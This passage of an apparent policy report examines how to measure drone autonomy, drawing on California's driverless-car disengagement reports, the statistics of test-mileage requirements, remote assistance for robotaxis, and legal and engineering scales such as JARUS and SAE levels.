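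Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. They suggested adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

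When no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That was too sweeping, because by the study's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that autonomous cars match the human injury rate.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still stop many crashes from killing people, whoever was driving. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that the test would require 1 million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's table gives 1.6 million, which is still feasible. The cars must cover that distance without a crash, so a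 fleet that drives only as well as humans would almost certainly fail.

Counting interventions takes Bishop's idea further. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, so Fleet A's interventions are roughly 110,000 times as frequent as those deaths. The mileage argument therefore still applies to intervention rates, but measuring them takes much less driving. Using interventions to prove safety would require a further argument connecting the two, but an autonomy rating doesn't need one because it is supposed to measure dependence on humans.

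Zhao and colleagues replied that RAND had ignored what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Their Bayesian method combines test results with prior evidence, such as checks on a simple emergency-stop system, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions the prior evidence allows. Assessors who are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million, while assessors who are only 10% confident need 476 million.

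The same method also gave results at a scale closer to that of drones. For a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, strong prior confidence reduced the requirement to less than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. The method's weak point is the prior, because an applicant would have a strong incentive to claim 90% confidence and the regulator would have to pay experts to check that claim. After a failure, the method can also require many more miles than the classical calculation. In one example with a single death, it required 3.9 billion miles instead of 243 million.

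Another reply is that waiting for evidence also does harm. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and David Groves model 500 scenarios in which introducing the cars sooner and letting them improve faster could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. That is a reason to collect evidence during limited operation, but it does not reduce the amount of evidence needed for a given claim.

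### What a trial has to pay for

The budget below is mostly in hours because trial sizes are easier to find than prices. It is for a hypothetical trial of 6,000 half-hour flights (3,000 flight hours) in which pilots intervened 60 times.

| Item | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Flying | Ten drones, six hours a day, for 50 days |
| Supervision | 3,000 pilot hours, with one pilot per drone |
| Recording | Time-stamped commands and requests, plus video, for every drone |
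| Labelling | Two reviewers spending 15 minutes on each intervention: 30 hours |
| Auditing | 300 flights without interventions, watched in full: 150 hours |
| Extra conditions | Up to 3,000 more flight hours for each condition that needs its own rate |
| Workload trial | About 34 people, each trying two systems |
| Software changes | Anything from a few extra tests to all 3,000 hours again |

Labelling takes little work here because there are few interventions, but an audit of 300 flights may be too small. Even if the auditors find no missed interventions in that sample, by the rule of three up to 1% of the other flights could still contain them. That is about 60 flights, enough to double the recorded rate. For a drone with a claimed rate of one intervention per 1,000 hours, reviewers would have to watch nearly every flight unless software could pick out the suspicious ones.

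The number of test hours needed depends on whether the regulator wants one average rate or a separate rate for each set of conditions. If 3,000 hours match the mix of weather and places in which the drone will work, they give one average rate for that mix. An equally good rate for each combination of wind or calm with farms, suburbs or cities would take 18,000 hours, because there are six combinations. EASA warns that arranging tests in the right surroundings may take considerable effort. Manufacturers can reduce the testing by restricting the conditions in which the drone flies. ASTM (2020), for example, limits its standard for reliability trials to drones that stay out of known icing and don't fly over open-air assemblies. The FAA (2022) likewise changed the basis for reliability tests of Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone from population density to the limits on where and how it may operate.

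The choice of pilots also affects the intervention rate, because novices tend to step in earlier. EASA wants manufacturers to plan for operators whose pilots have limited experience, though experts may fly the riskier tests. The FAA's criteria for another drone (2022) require testing with pilots of average skill. Both policies make the results more realistic, but a manufacturer may have to recruit and train people it would not otherwise employ.

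Measuring workload requires a separate experiment with human subjects. The studies of mobile robots described earlier used 16 and 27 people. If each person tries both systems, the experiment needs about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, meaning an average difference of half a standard deviation. Participants also need time to learn each control station, or the experiment will partly measure their unfamiliarity with it.

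Software changes may add the most to the testing needed. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for checking driverless cars, argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. EASA is less strict. It requires manufacturers to freeze the configuration before the trial, and if they change it, they must run extra tests to show that the earlier hours still count. In extreme cases they must repeat the whole trial. If the invented manufacturer updated its software every 30 days, its ten drones would fly only 1,800 hours on each version. Even with no interventions, those hours would support a limit of only about 1 intervention per 600 hours.

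Zhao and colleagues tested whether past trends could supply the missing evidence. They applied several reliability-growth models, which forecast failures as engineers fix faults, to 528 takeovers that Waymo had reported over 51 months of testing in California. The models disagreed at first, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correction for past errors, the more accurate ones predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Such forecasts could help a company plan its testing. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a bad update would not affect the forecast until the next failure, so a regulator cannot rely on the forecast to approve the latest version.

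### Reducing the cost

**Simulation** saves flight hours and makes rare conditions easy to repeat. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the idea of driving a car's software for tens of billions of miles in a virtual world. EASA also lets manufacturers replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests if they give at least the same confidence in the design. Simulation adds the assumption that the simulator reproduces the situations in which the drone needs help. If it leaves out the gusts behind tall buildings, and those gusts cause a third of all interventions, the simulated rate will be a third too low however many hours are simulated.

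Interventions are also harder to simulate than crashes because they depend on a person. Software can simulate a thousand flights at once, but a real pilot can supervise them only at normal speed. The alternative is to simulate the pilot too, with a rule for when a person would step in. That rule would need its own validation, because novices and veterans behaved so differently when they watched the same recordings.

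**Pooling** several fleets lets operators share the flight hours a trial needs. The CAA may accept combined hours if the operators demonstrate that their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. Ten operators could then contribute 300 hours each to a 3,000-hour trial. If the fleets are not equivalent, the pooled rate can be precise but wrong for an individual fleet. The two invented fleets together had 16 interventions in 800 hours, a rate of 2 per 100 hours with an exact interval of 1.1 to 3.2. This interval is narrower than Fleet A's, but it excludes the rate observed in Fleet B.

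Pooled records can be hard to interpret, as a dispute over drone flyaways shows. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper from an association of drone operators, argues that regulators' current assumptions about flyaways are unrealistic and not based on real data. It defines a flyaway as a flight that leaves its intended area through loss of control and ends outside it. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) reports that the association found a single flyaway in logs from 2011 to 2023, covering many models, and that the manufacturer DJI contributed data from 5.4 million flight hours on two of its products. The association credits its pilots, who it says usually regained control before a flyaway could occur. If so, the low count partly reflects successful interventions and could not show how well the same drones would manage alone.

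**Sequential testing** shortens a trial by letting the regulator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the regulator wants to approve drones that need help once in 5,000 hours and refuse those that need it once in 1,000, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake. A fixed-length trial would take about 9,200 hours, and a drone would pass with up to four interventions. A sequential trial could approve a drone after about 3,700 hours with no interventions. Each intervention would add about 2,000 hours to that requirement. The trial could refuse a drone whose third intervention came before about 2,350 hours. On average, a drone that needs help once in 5,000 hours would fly less than 6,000 hours in the trial, and one that needs it once in 1,000 would fly roughly 4,000.

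The rate has to stay steady throughout, and the regulator has to fix these stopping rules in advance. Otherwise a manufacturer could start again after each intervention and submit only the run without one. A drone exactly at the limit of 1 per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours without an intervention, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A regulator can prevent this by requiring manufacturers to register every trial before it begins.

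The CAA also allows operators to build up evidence in stages. An operator approved to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre may move up to areas with 5,000 after 3,000 hours without losing control. This lets paying customers fund much of the testing. But the operator must show that the denser areas bring no new hazards, or test and analyse any they do.

**Automatic logging** reduces the work of recording and much of the labelling. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國無人機飛行逾 6500 萬次 FAA 新規將重塑產業責任* (方, 2026), AirData has recorded more than 65 million flights by over 850,000 drones, and adds about a million flights a month. The Californian utility PG&E uses AirData's platform to automate the flight, staff and maintenance records required for flights beyond visual line of sight. If the average flight lasted only ten minutes, a month's flights would total nearly 170,000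 hours. For a single drone model, that would be enough to estimate a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours to within 20%. Spread over hundreds of models and many kinds of work, the same hours would give much less precise estimates for each.

The new assumption is that the software recognises interventions correctly. A program can detect that a pilot moved a control, but the command alone doesn't show whether the pilot was avoiding a crane or getting a better camera angle. If half of the logged takeovers were for camera angles, the measured rate would be twice the true one, and a bigger database would make the figure look more precise without correcting it. Reviewers would have to label a sample by hand to estimate the error, and repeat this whenever the manufacturer changed the controls.

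## Intervention reports in the regulation of driverless cars

The fullest public record of interventions that people classified by hand comes from California. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made companies that tested driverless cars on public roads report when a human had to take over. The DMV dropped the requirement in April 2026, largely because the companies persuaded it that the counts were a poor measure of safety. But an autonomy rating is supposed to measure dependence on people, and the new rules leave out much of what the old reports recorded about that dependence.

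### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* called a reportable takeover a disengagement. In a car with a test driver, this meant switching off the autonomous mode because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately. In a car without a driver, it meant switching the system off because the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. A test driver who took the wheel for another reason, such as to pull into a car wash, did not have to report the intervention.

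Every company with a testing permit had to file a yearly report. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what had switched the system off, and the cause in plain language. It also gave each car's monthly miles in autonomous mode. Companies did not have to record how long the human then drove, so one can calculate an intervention rate from the reports but not an intervention time share.

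The requirement had large gaps. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists exclusions including testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles over roughly the same period, so most of Waymo's driving cannot have been covered.

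The number of test miles varied widely from year to year. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) counts 48 reports for 2018 and a fourfold rise in mileage from about 500,000 the year before. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) records a fall from 9,068,861 miles in 2023 to 4,498,066 in 2024. The total passed 9 million again in 2025.

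Most readers cared more about how far each company's cars drove between disengagements. The figures below come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Claims Journal (2020), Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

| Reporting year | Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo | 5,600 |
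| 2018 | Waymo | 11,000 |
| 2019 | Zoox | about 1,700 |
| 2019 | Apple | about 118 |
| 2021 | Apple | 20 (662 disengagements in 13,272 miles) |
| 2025 | Zoox | 60,682 (20 in 1,213,646 miles) |
| 2025 | Waymo | 19,234 (174 in 3,346,709 miles) |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 (244 in 157,561 miles) |

### Why the rates did not allow comparison

The California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so the table is a poor basis for ranking the companies. In 2025, Zoox's cars went about three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, given that Zoox had 20 disengagements and Waymo had 174, but the gap doesn't show that Zoox's cars needed a third as much help.

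One reason is that the companies drove on different roads. Suppose a car needs help once in 50,000 miles on motorways and once in 1,000 miles in city centres. A company that drives 90% of its miles on motorways and the rest in city centres will report about 8,500 miles per disengagement. A company that reverses those shares will report about 1,100 with the same car. The DMV could not correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each type of road, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove.

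The distance between disengagements also depends on the purpose of the testing. Engineers looking for faults in new software will test it on roads they expect to be difficult, while a company preparing for a launch will keep to the routes it plans to serve. Apple's distance between disengagements fell from about 118 miles to 20 in two years. Its software may have got worse, or its engineers may have tested it on harder tasks. Companies could also do their hardest testing outside California. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* notes that many teams tested outside the state, some for most of their miles.

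The count of takeovers also depended on the judgment of two people. The safety driver had to decide whether to take over. Robohub explains that companies typically told drivers to do so if they had any doubt, but drivers and companies differed in what made them doubtful. Afterwards, somebody at the company had to decide whether the takeover had been necessary for safety. Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to find out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

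The second judgment could make the reported rate several times higher or lower. Suppose two companies each record 40 takeovers by uneasy drivers in 100,000 miles. One reports all 40. The other replays the incidents, concludes that 30 would have ended harmlessly without a takeover, and reports the remaining 10. The first company's rate is four times as high, although its cars needed no more help. Both companies could defend their reports, because the rule covers takeovers that safe operation "requires".

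The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) also notes that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, and that the DMV was suspending one company's permit for failing to file a report. An incomplete report is harder to notice than a missing one, because the companies sent summaries of their disengagements without the underlying logs.

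A company could therefore improve its score by choosing easier roads or interpreting the definition of a disengagement more narrowly. It could also tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would be the most dangerous option. Giving the car two more seconds to notice a cyclist might avoid a disengagement, but the car might also hit the cyclist. Nobody can tell from yearly totals whether any company gave such an instruction. Companies would be more tempted to lower their counts in these ways if the regulator used the counts to decide what they could do next.

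### The case for keeping the reports

Even a poor measure can be useful when there is no other. In 2020, Claims Journal called the figures the "only standardized measure of this technology available to the public" in the United States. In 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International reported a similar argument from Consumer Watchdog, which said that disengagement and crash reports gave insight into the state of the technology and wanted companies to keep disclosing them once their cars were carrying the public. The California Legislature's 2024 bill *AB3061* would have required disengagement reports from deployed cars too.

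Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with other companies. Waymo's distance between disengagements roughly doubled from 2017 to 2018. If its roads and reporting practice stayed much the same, its cars probably needed less help. Zhao and colleagues' forecasts from Waymo's reports rest on the same assumption. But a company can change its routes or reporting practice between years, so a regulator would need to ask about both.

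The written descriptions may have been more useful to the DMV than the totals. If a company's cars repeatedly fail at roadworks, an official can ask what the company is doing about it, even if rivals count such failures differently. The California DMV said in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that it used the reports to discuss development and fixes with manufacturers, and would continue to do so.

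### How California replaced them

That document, from April 2025, proposed fixes to the reports. Companies would file monthly instead of yearly and use standard categories. They would have to report almost any takeover, "irrespective of the results of simulations", except in planned tests or when a car reached the edge of its approved area. The DMV also intended to use the reports when companies applied to test without a driver. These changes would have dealt with the simulator problem, but they would also have made a safety driver's caution count more against the company.

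The industry collectively opposed the plan, and the DMV reversed it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the companies' argument that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, particularly during testing, which need not indicate any failure. The department therefore no longer regards disengagements as the most meaningful measure of safety performance. Its new rules, which it finalised on 28 April 2026, require these records instead:

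| Record | What triggers it | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing |
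| Mileage | Driving in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |
| Crash | A crash that federal rules require the company to report | Testing and deployment |
| Police notice | An officer alleges that the car broke a traffic law | Testing and deployment |

The new records have clear advantages. They cover deployed cars, which now do most of the driving. For each system failure, a company testing with a driver must give the time, the coordinates and a category of cause. Immobilisations are much harder to dispute than disengagements, because the test is whether somebody had to go and move the car. The company must report how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

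The system-failure record measures dependence on people less well than the April 2025 proposal would have. If a safety driver takes over five times in a day because the car passes too close to parked lorries, the company could still report no system failures, provided the car was working as its engineers intended. The company also still has to judge whether a driver took over in response to a malfunction. If a car heads towards a row of cones, one engineer might blame a software fault and another an unusual layout.

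The old definition was also unclear. The California DMV describes the former rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Given this discrepancy, companies could hardly have been expected to apply the rule consistently.

### Remote assistance

Driverless cars also get help that no disengagement count would include. When a robotaxi cannot resolve a situation, such as a lane that seems to be closed, it can send a question to a person in an office. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal while it continues to drive itself.

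Advice that changes what the car does is an intervention, even if the autonomous mode never switches off. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject a suggestion, which may be true in general, but this car followed a bad one.

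In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervene. All seven refused to say, though they were more willing to describe what the workers can do. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo said it had never used remote driving on American roads. Some of its staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla said its workers could drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Its policy director called this "the last resort" in a letter that the website techyes quotes.

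Waymo has also published staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles and gives more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including any time they spend waiting.

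These figures limit how much help the cars could be getting, but they barely constrain the intervention rate. If agents were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, they would handle about 700,000 requests a week, or one every six miles. If they were busy 5% of the time and each request took two minutes, they would handle fewer than 18,000, or one every 230 miles. Both scenarios are guesses consistent with what Waymo has published.

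The companies say the cars remain responsible for the driving and can do it safely without help. Markey replies that a car which often needs guidance still relies heavily on people, whoever controls the steering. His argument is the better one for an autonomy rating. The companies are describing who performs the driving task, which is a legitimate basis for a rule about licences or duties, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many cars would be stuck if no one were available to guide them. In a release accompanying his findings, Markey's office says he has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

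California's new rules will not fill this gap. In April 2025, the California DMV acknowledged that remote assistants resolve many stops, and chose to count only stops where the company had to retrieve the car. Under the final definition, a stop that ends when an assistant suggests another lane is not an immobilisation. The DMV also dropped a plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants, partly because they do not drive the cars. Companies must still train them and check their driving licences.

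A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much the definition could leave out. Traffic signals failed, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Under the new rules, only the stops that ended with someone driving or retrieving the car would count as immobilisations. The others would go unreported, even if a remote assistant had to help with every one.

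### What crash rates measure

Crash rates are a better measure of safety than intervention reports. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about the safety of the whole service, including the remote assistants, but it doesn't show how often the assistants helped.

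A good crash record doesn't settle every safety question either. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they had driven into construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV was responding to particular incidents in particular conditions, which an average over 270 million miles can easily hide.

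### What carries over to aircraft

California let each company classify its interventions before reporting them. An aviation regulator would do better to require a record of every command and have someone other than the operator classify the commands afterwards, or at least check a sample. This should be easier with drones than with cars, because a remote pilot can act on the aircraft only through the control station, so a recorder there would capture nearly everything. The regulator should also collect flight hours under the same headings as interventions. For example, if operators report whether each intervention happened over a city or farmland, they also need to report the hours flown over each.

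Future drone operations will probably resemble remote assistance more than supervision by a safety driver. On a highly automated drone, the FAA's proposed flight coordinators might do little more than approve a new route or choose a landing site. A log of manual steering alone would omit this help, as would the FAA's proposed records. Disengagement reports similarly omitted the advice given to robotaxis.

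California's immobilisation record is harder to apply to drones. A car whose software cannot handle a situation can stop until someone retrieves it, although it may block a fire engine. A multicopter can hover only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. The nearest equivalent is an unplanned landing, which is just as easy to verify because the drone is not where it should be. But a pilot who helps in time will often prevent the landing, so the count would mainly include cases where help failed or came too late.

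Intervention rates from cars with safety drivers are also a poor guide to how often remote pilots will intervene. A safety driver sees the road directly and can brake at once, while a remote pilot sees less and sees it late. The average one-way delays that the companies reported to Markey ranged from about 80 to 300 milliseconds. Some pilots might take over earlier to allow for the delay, and others might miss a problem they would have noticed on board.

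The largest difference is scale. If Waymo's whole fleet needed a takeover once every 19,234 miles, as its test cars did in 2025, it would have about 200 takeovers a week, enough to estimate the rate to within 20% in four days. Ten drones, each flying six hours a day with one intervention per 1,000 hours, would need more than four years for an equally precise estimate.

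## Legal definitions and levels based on the human's role

A regulator that cannot wait four years for an intervention rate can instead check who is able to intervene, or who is supposed to. An inspector can usually learn both from the aircraft's design and the operator's manual before the first commercial flight. European and British law distinguish aircraft by whether the pilot can intervene. Most numbered scales that engineers have published rank the role that a designer or operator gives the human.

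### Whether the remote pilot is able to intervene

Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which governs drone operations in the European Union, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". After leaving the EU, Britain kept that definition and the matching definition of a remote pilot, who either flies the aircraft by hand or, while it flies automatically, monitors its course and can change it at any time. *Aviation Autonomy* notes that these definitions set a high bar for autonomous operations and a low one for remotely piloted operations.

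The Law Commission's 2024 consultation paper for *Aviation Autonomy* cites official guidance that a drone following stored instructions is flying automatically, not autonomously, if its pilot could still intervene. Under the same guidance, a drone that loses its link and flies home by a stored emergency procedure is not autonomous either, even though nobody can influence it on the way back. The Commission adds that the definition appears to apply to a whole operation rather than to one phase of it.

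Canada's regulations classify the system's design instead of the operation, calling a system autonomous if it is "not designed to allow pilot intervention" in managing the flight. If an operator deliberately flew a drone with a working radio across a region without reception, the operation might count as autonomous in Europe, but the system would not in Canada, because its designers provided for intervention.

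Official British documents also use "autonomous" in a second sense. Guidance the CAA issued in 2022 describes an autonomous drone as "a system that will do everything for itself", including talking to air traffic controllers and recovering from faults. The CAA knew of no drone that could do this, though many much simpler machines would meet the legal definition.

Two hypothetical aircraft show how much the two senses of "autonomous" differ. One is a foam glider launched with forty stored waypoints and no radio. The other is a delivery drone that plans its own routes, avoids helicopters and chooses where to land. Its pilot has a working link but has not used it in 5,000 flights. Under the legal definition, the glider's flight is autonomous and the delivery drone's is remotely piloted.

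That result is a poor guide to how much each aircraft depends on people. Fitting the glider with a cheap radio would move it into the other class, though it would need no more help. Removing the delivery drone's radio would cause its flights to be classed as autonomous, and would probably make them more dangerous. The ability-to-intervene test therefore does badly on two of the six tests for a candidate property, because it does not track dependence and an applicant can change the result by adding or removing a part.

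The answers are sensible for liability, though. Nobody could have stopped the glider from hitting a greenhouse after launch, so it would make little sense to blame a pilot for not turning it. Somebody could have turned the delivery drone, so a court may want to know why that person didn't.

### What the Law Commission recommends

The Commission published its final report *Aviation Autonomy* on 20 May 2026, and the government is due to respond in full within a year. The report would keep the present definition of a remote pilot, so a person who oversees an automatic flight and steps in only by exception would still count as a remote pilot. On commercial air transport flights, that person would have the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander.

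*Aviation Autonomy* recommends against creating a separate "flight supervisor" role, partly because a supervisor would be difficult to distinguish from a remote pilot. It also argues that the existing remote pilot role is sufficient and fits both the current rules and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and that nobody yet has enough experience to define a supervisor for every kind of operation. The Commission also wants aviation law to define the operator consistently, because the operator will have more responsibility when no pilot can intervene.

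The Commission found the law uncertain on whether one person may pilot several drones at once. Outside the lowest-risk category, no rule specifically prohibits this or clearly allows it. If the authorities decide to permit it, the Commission wants the regulations to state that one remote pilot can serve several aircraft at once, with the CAA deciding the number case by case. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes the full report's explanation that a fixed limit in legislation "would risk being arbitrary".

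The Commission was more cautious about aircraft that switch between piloted and autonomous flight. It found that the industry and regulators had discussed the subject very little, and it did not recommend a general change to allow switching. If the government permits it, the rules should set the conditions for a transfer of control and state who is legally responsible before, during and after the transfer.

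The middle of a transfer of control is likely to be the hardest part. Suppose a drone cruises by itself and then signals a pilot to land it. The pilot accepts control at 14:02:10, and the drone hits a crane at 14:02:13. The pilot could send commands for three seconds before the crash, but probably needed longer to find the crane on the screen. A workable rule would need a minimum notice period and a time-stamped record of the handover.

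Such a rule would also help with routes that have predictable gaps in reception. If a drone loses its link for ten minutes in the same valley on every flight, the gap is part of the plan, and the guidance on emergency procedures doesn't clearly cover it.

### How much time the pilot has

Checking whether a pilot can intervene takes little effort, but an inspector should look for more than an override button at the control station. The pilot also needs reception along the whole route, a picture clear enough to recognise trouble, and time to respond.

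Suppose a drone alerts its pilot to a helicopter 600 metres away, and the two aircraft are closing at 60 metres per second, so they will meet in ten seconds. If the pilot takes six seconds to understand the situation and choose a response, and the command takes one second to reach the aircraft and move its controls, the drone has three seconds to get clear. If the alert comes at 300 metres, the aircraft will meet in five seconds, before the pilot has chosen a response, even though the override works equally well in both cases.

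The legal definition gives no minimum time. A regulator could set one by requiring the pilot to complete a set of manoeuvres in a trial, including some where reception is worst. The result should remain valid after most software updates, since they don't change the radio or the controls. An update that changes when the drone raises an alert, or which commands it may refuse, would require a new trial.

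### The JARUS levels

JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, is a group of regulatory experts from 63 countries, EASA and the air traffic body EUROCONTROL. In 2023 it published a scale that divides automation by what the human and the machine each do. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates the scale with airspeed control.

| JARUS level | The human's role | Airspeed |
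|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual operation | Does everything | The pilot works the throttle without an airspeed reading |
| 1: Assisted operation | Does the task with information from the machine | The system displays the speed and its limits, and the pilot adjusts the throttle |
| 2: Task reduction | Leads, while the machine does part of the work | The pilot sets a speed, and the machine adjusts the throttle to hold it |
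| 3: Supervised automation | Watches continuously and intervenes as needed | The machine chooses the speed under the pilot's supervision |
| 4: Manage by exception | Need not watch, but must be available if the machine raises an alert | The machine chooses the speed and alerts the pilot if it passes a preset limit |
| 5: Full automation | Cannot intervene in real time | Nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene |

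JARUS considers the human to be in control up to level 2, and the machine from level 3. In the airspeed example, control passes to the machine when it starts choosing the speed instead of just holding it. The machine may do exactly the same work at levels 3 and 4. The difference is whether the pilot has to keep watching, which an inspector who looks only at the aircraft could easily miss.

Level 5 is ambiguous because its definition requires that the human be unable to intervene, while the airspeed example requires only that nobody expect the human to intervene. According to the Law Commission's 2024 paper for *Aviation Autonomy*, JARUS elsewhere describes full automation as the state in which a supervisor is "not required (or able)" to interfere. The National Research Council and the International Civil Aviation Organization were divided by the same difference between "does not require"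 and "does not allow". The delivery drone with the unused link might be level 5 on one reading and only level 4 on the other.

Level 4 fits awkwardly with British law as well. The legal definition of a remote pilot mentions both monitoring the aircraft's course and being able to change it, but a level 4 pilot does not have to monitor anything in real time. The Law Commission would still call this person a remote pilot because it treats the ability to intervene as decisive. That reading is reasonable, but it means a regulator can no longer tell from the pilot's legal title whether anyone is watching the flight.

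### Why JARUS rates functions and not whole aircraft

A drone's "follow me" mode, in which it films a moving person, shows why a single level for the whole aircraft would be misleading. EU Drone Port explains that the mode combines several functions, including sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles, and that each may be at a different level. Suppose the drone keeps itself stable at level 5 and tracks the person at level 4, but only warns of obstacles, at level 1. An average would put it between levels 3 and 4, which might suggest that its user can look away, even though the user has to watch for obstacles such as trees.

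JARUS also attaches each rating to an operational design domain. A camera that recognises power lines in daylight may miss them at dusk, so the same function could be at level 4 until sunset and at level 2 afterwards. A manufacturer can also reach a high level by choosing a narrow domain, such as flights over a fenced field in light wind with nobody below, where a human would rarely be useful.

This precision requires many ratings. A drone with eight functions and four sets of operating conditions would have 32. A specialist could use them to find the functions that need the closest review. JARUS also assesses the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulators at each level. But a licensing officer who has to put the drone in one class needs a rule for combining the ratings. Using the lowest rating would be the most cautious choice, but then a single manual function,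 such as switching on the landing light, could put a highly automated drone at level 0.

### The SAE driving levels

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014 and revised them in 2021. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes them as dividing responsibility between the user and the driving system. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road, even if the car steers and controls its speed. At level 3, the system drives in limited conditions but may ask the human to take over. At level 4, it must also bring the car to safety itself when something goes wrong, and at level 5 it can do so wherever a human could drive.

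The JARUS and SAE scales both run from 0 to 5, but the same number can describe different roles:

| Who does what | JARUS | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does the task, and a human watches continuously | 3 | 2 |
| The machine does the task, and a human responds when it asks for help | 4 | 3 |
| The machine does the task and is its own fallback, in limited conditions | 5 | 4 |
| The machine does the task and is its own fallback in all conditions | No separate level | 5 |

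The match is only approximate, because JARUS rates single functions and SAE rates the whole driving task while an automated feature is on. Still, an official who copied a "level 3" rule from cars to drones could end up requiring constant supervision where the original rule let the driver look away.

SAE levels depend on what the manufacturer intends. A feature designed for a driver who watches the road is level 2, however rarely that driver has to act. A car that needs help every 20 miles and one that needs it every 20,000 miles can both be level 2. The level is therefore easy to establish from documents, but a manufacturer can keep a capable system at a low level, and leave responsibility with the driver, by stating in the manual that the driver must watch the road.

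British law on self-driving cars limits this freedom by adding a test of performance. According to the 2024 paper for *Aviation Autonomy*, the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that somebody has designed or adapted the car to travel autonomously and that the car can do so safely and legally. The regulator examines the role the car is intended to fill and must see evidence that the car can fill it. Combining intention with performance in this way would also work for drones.

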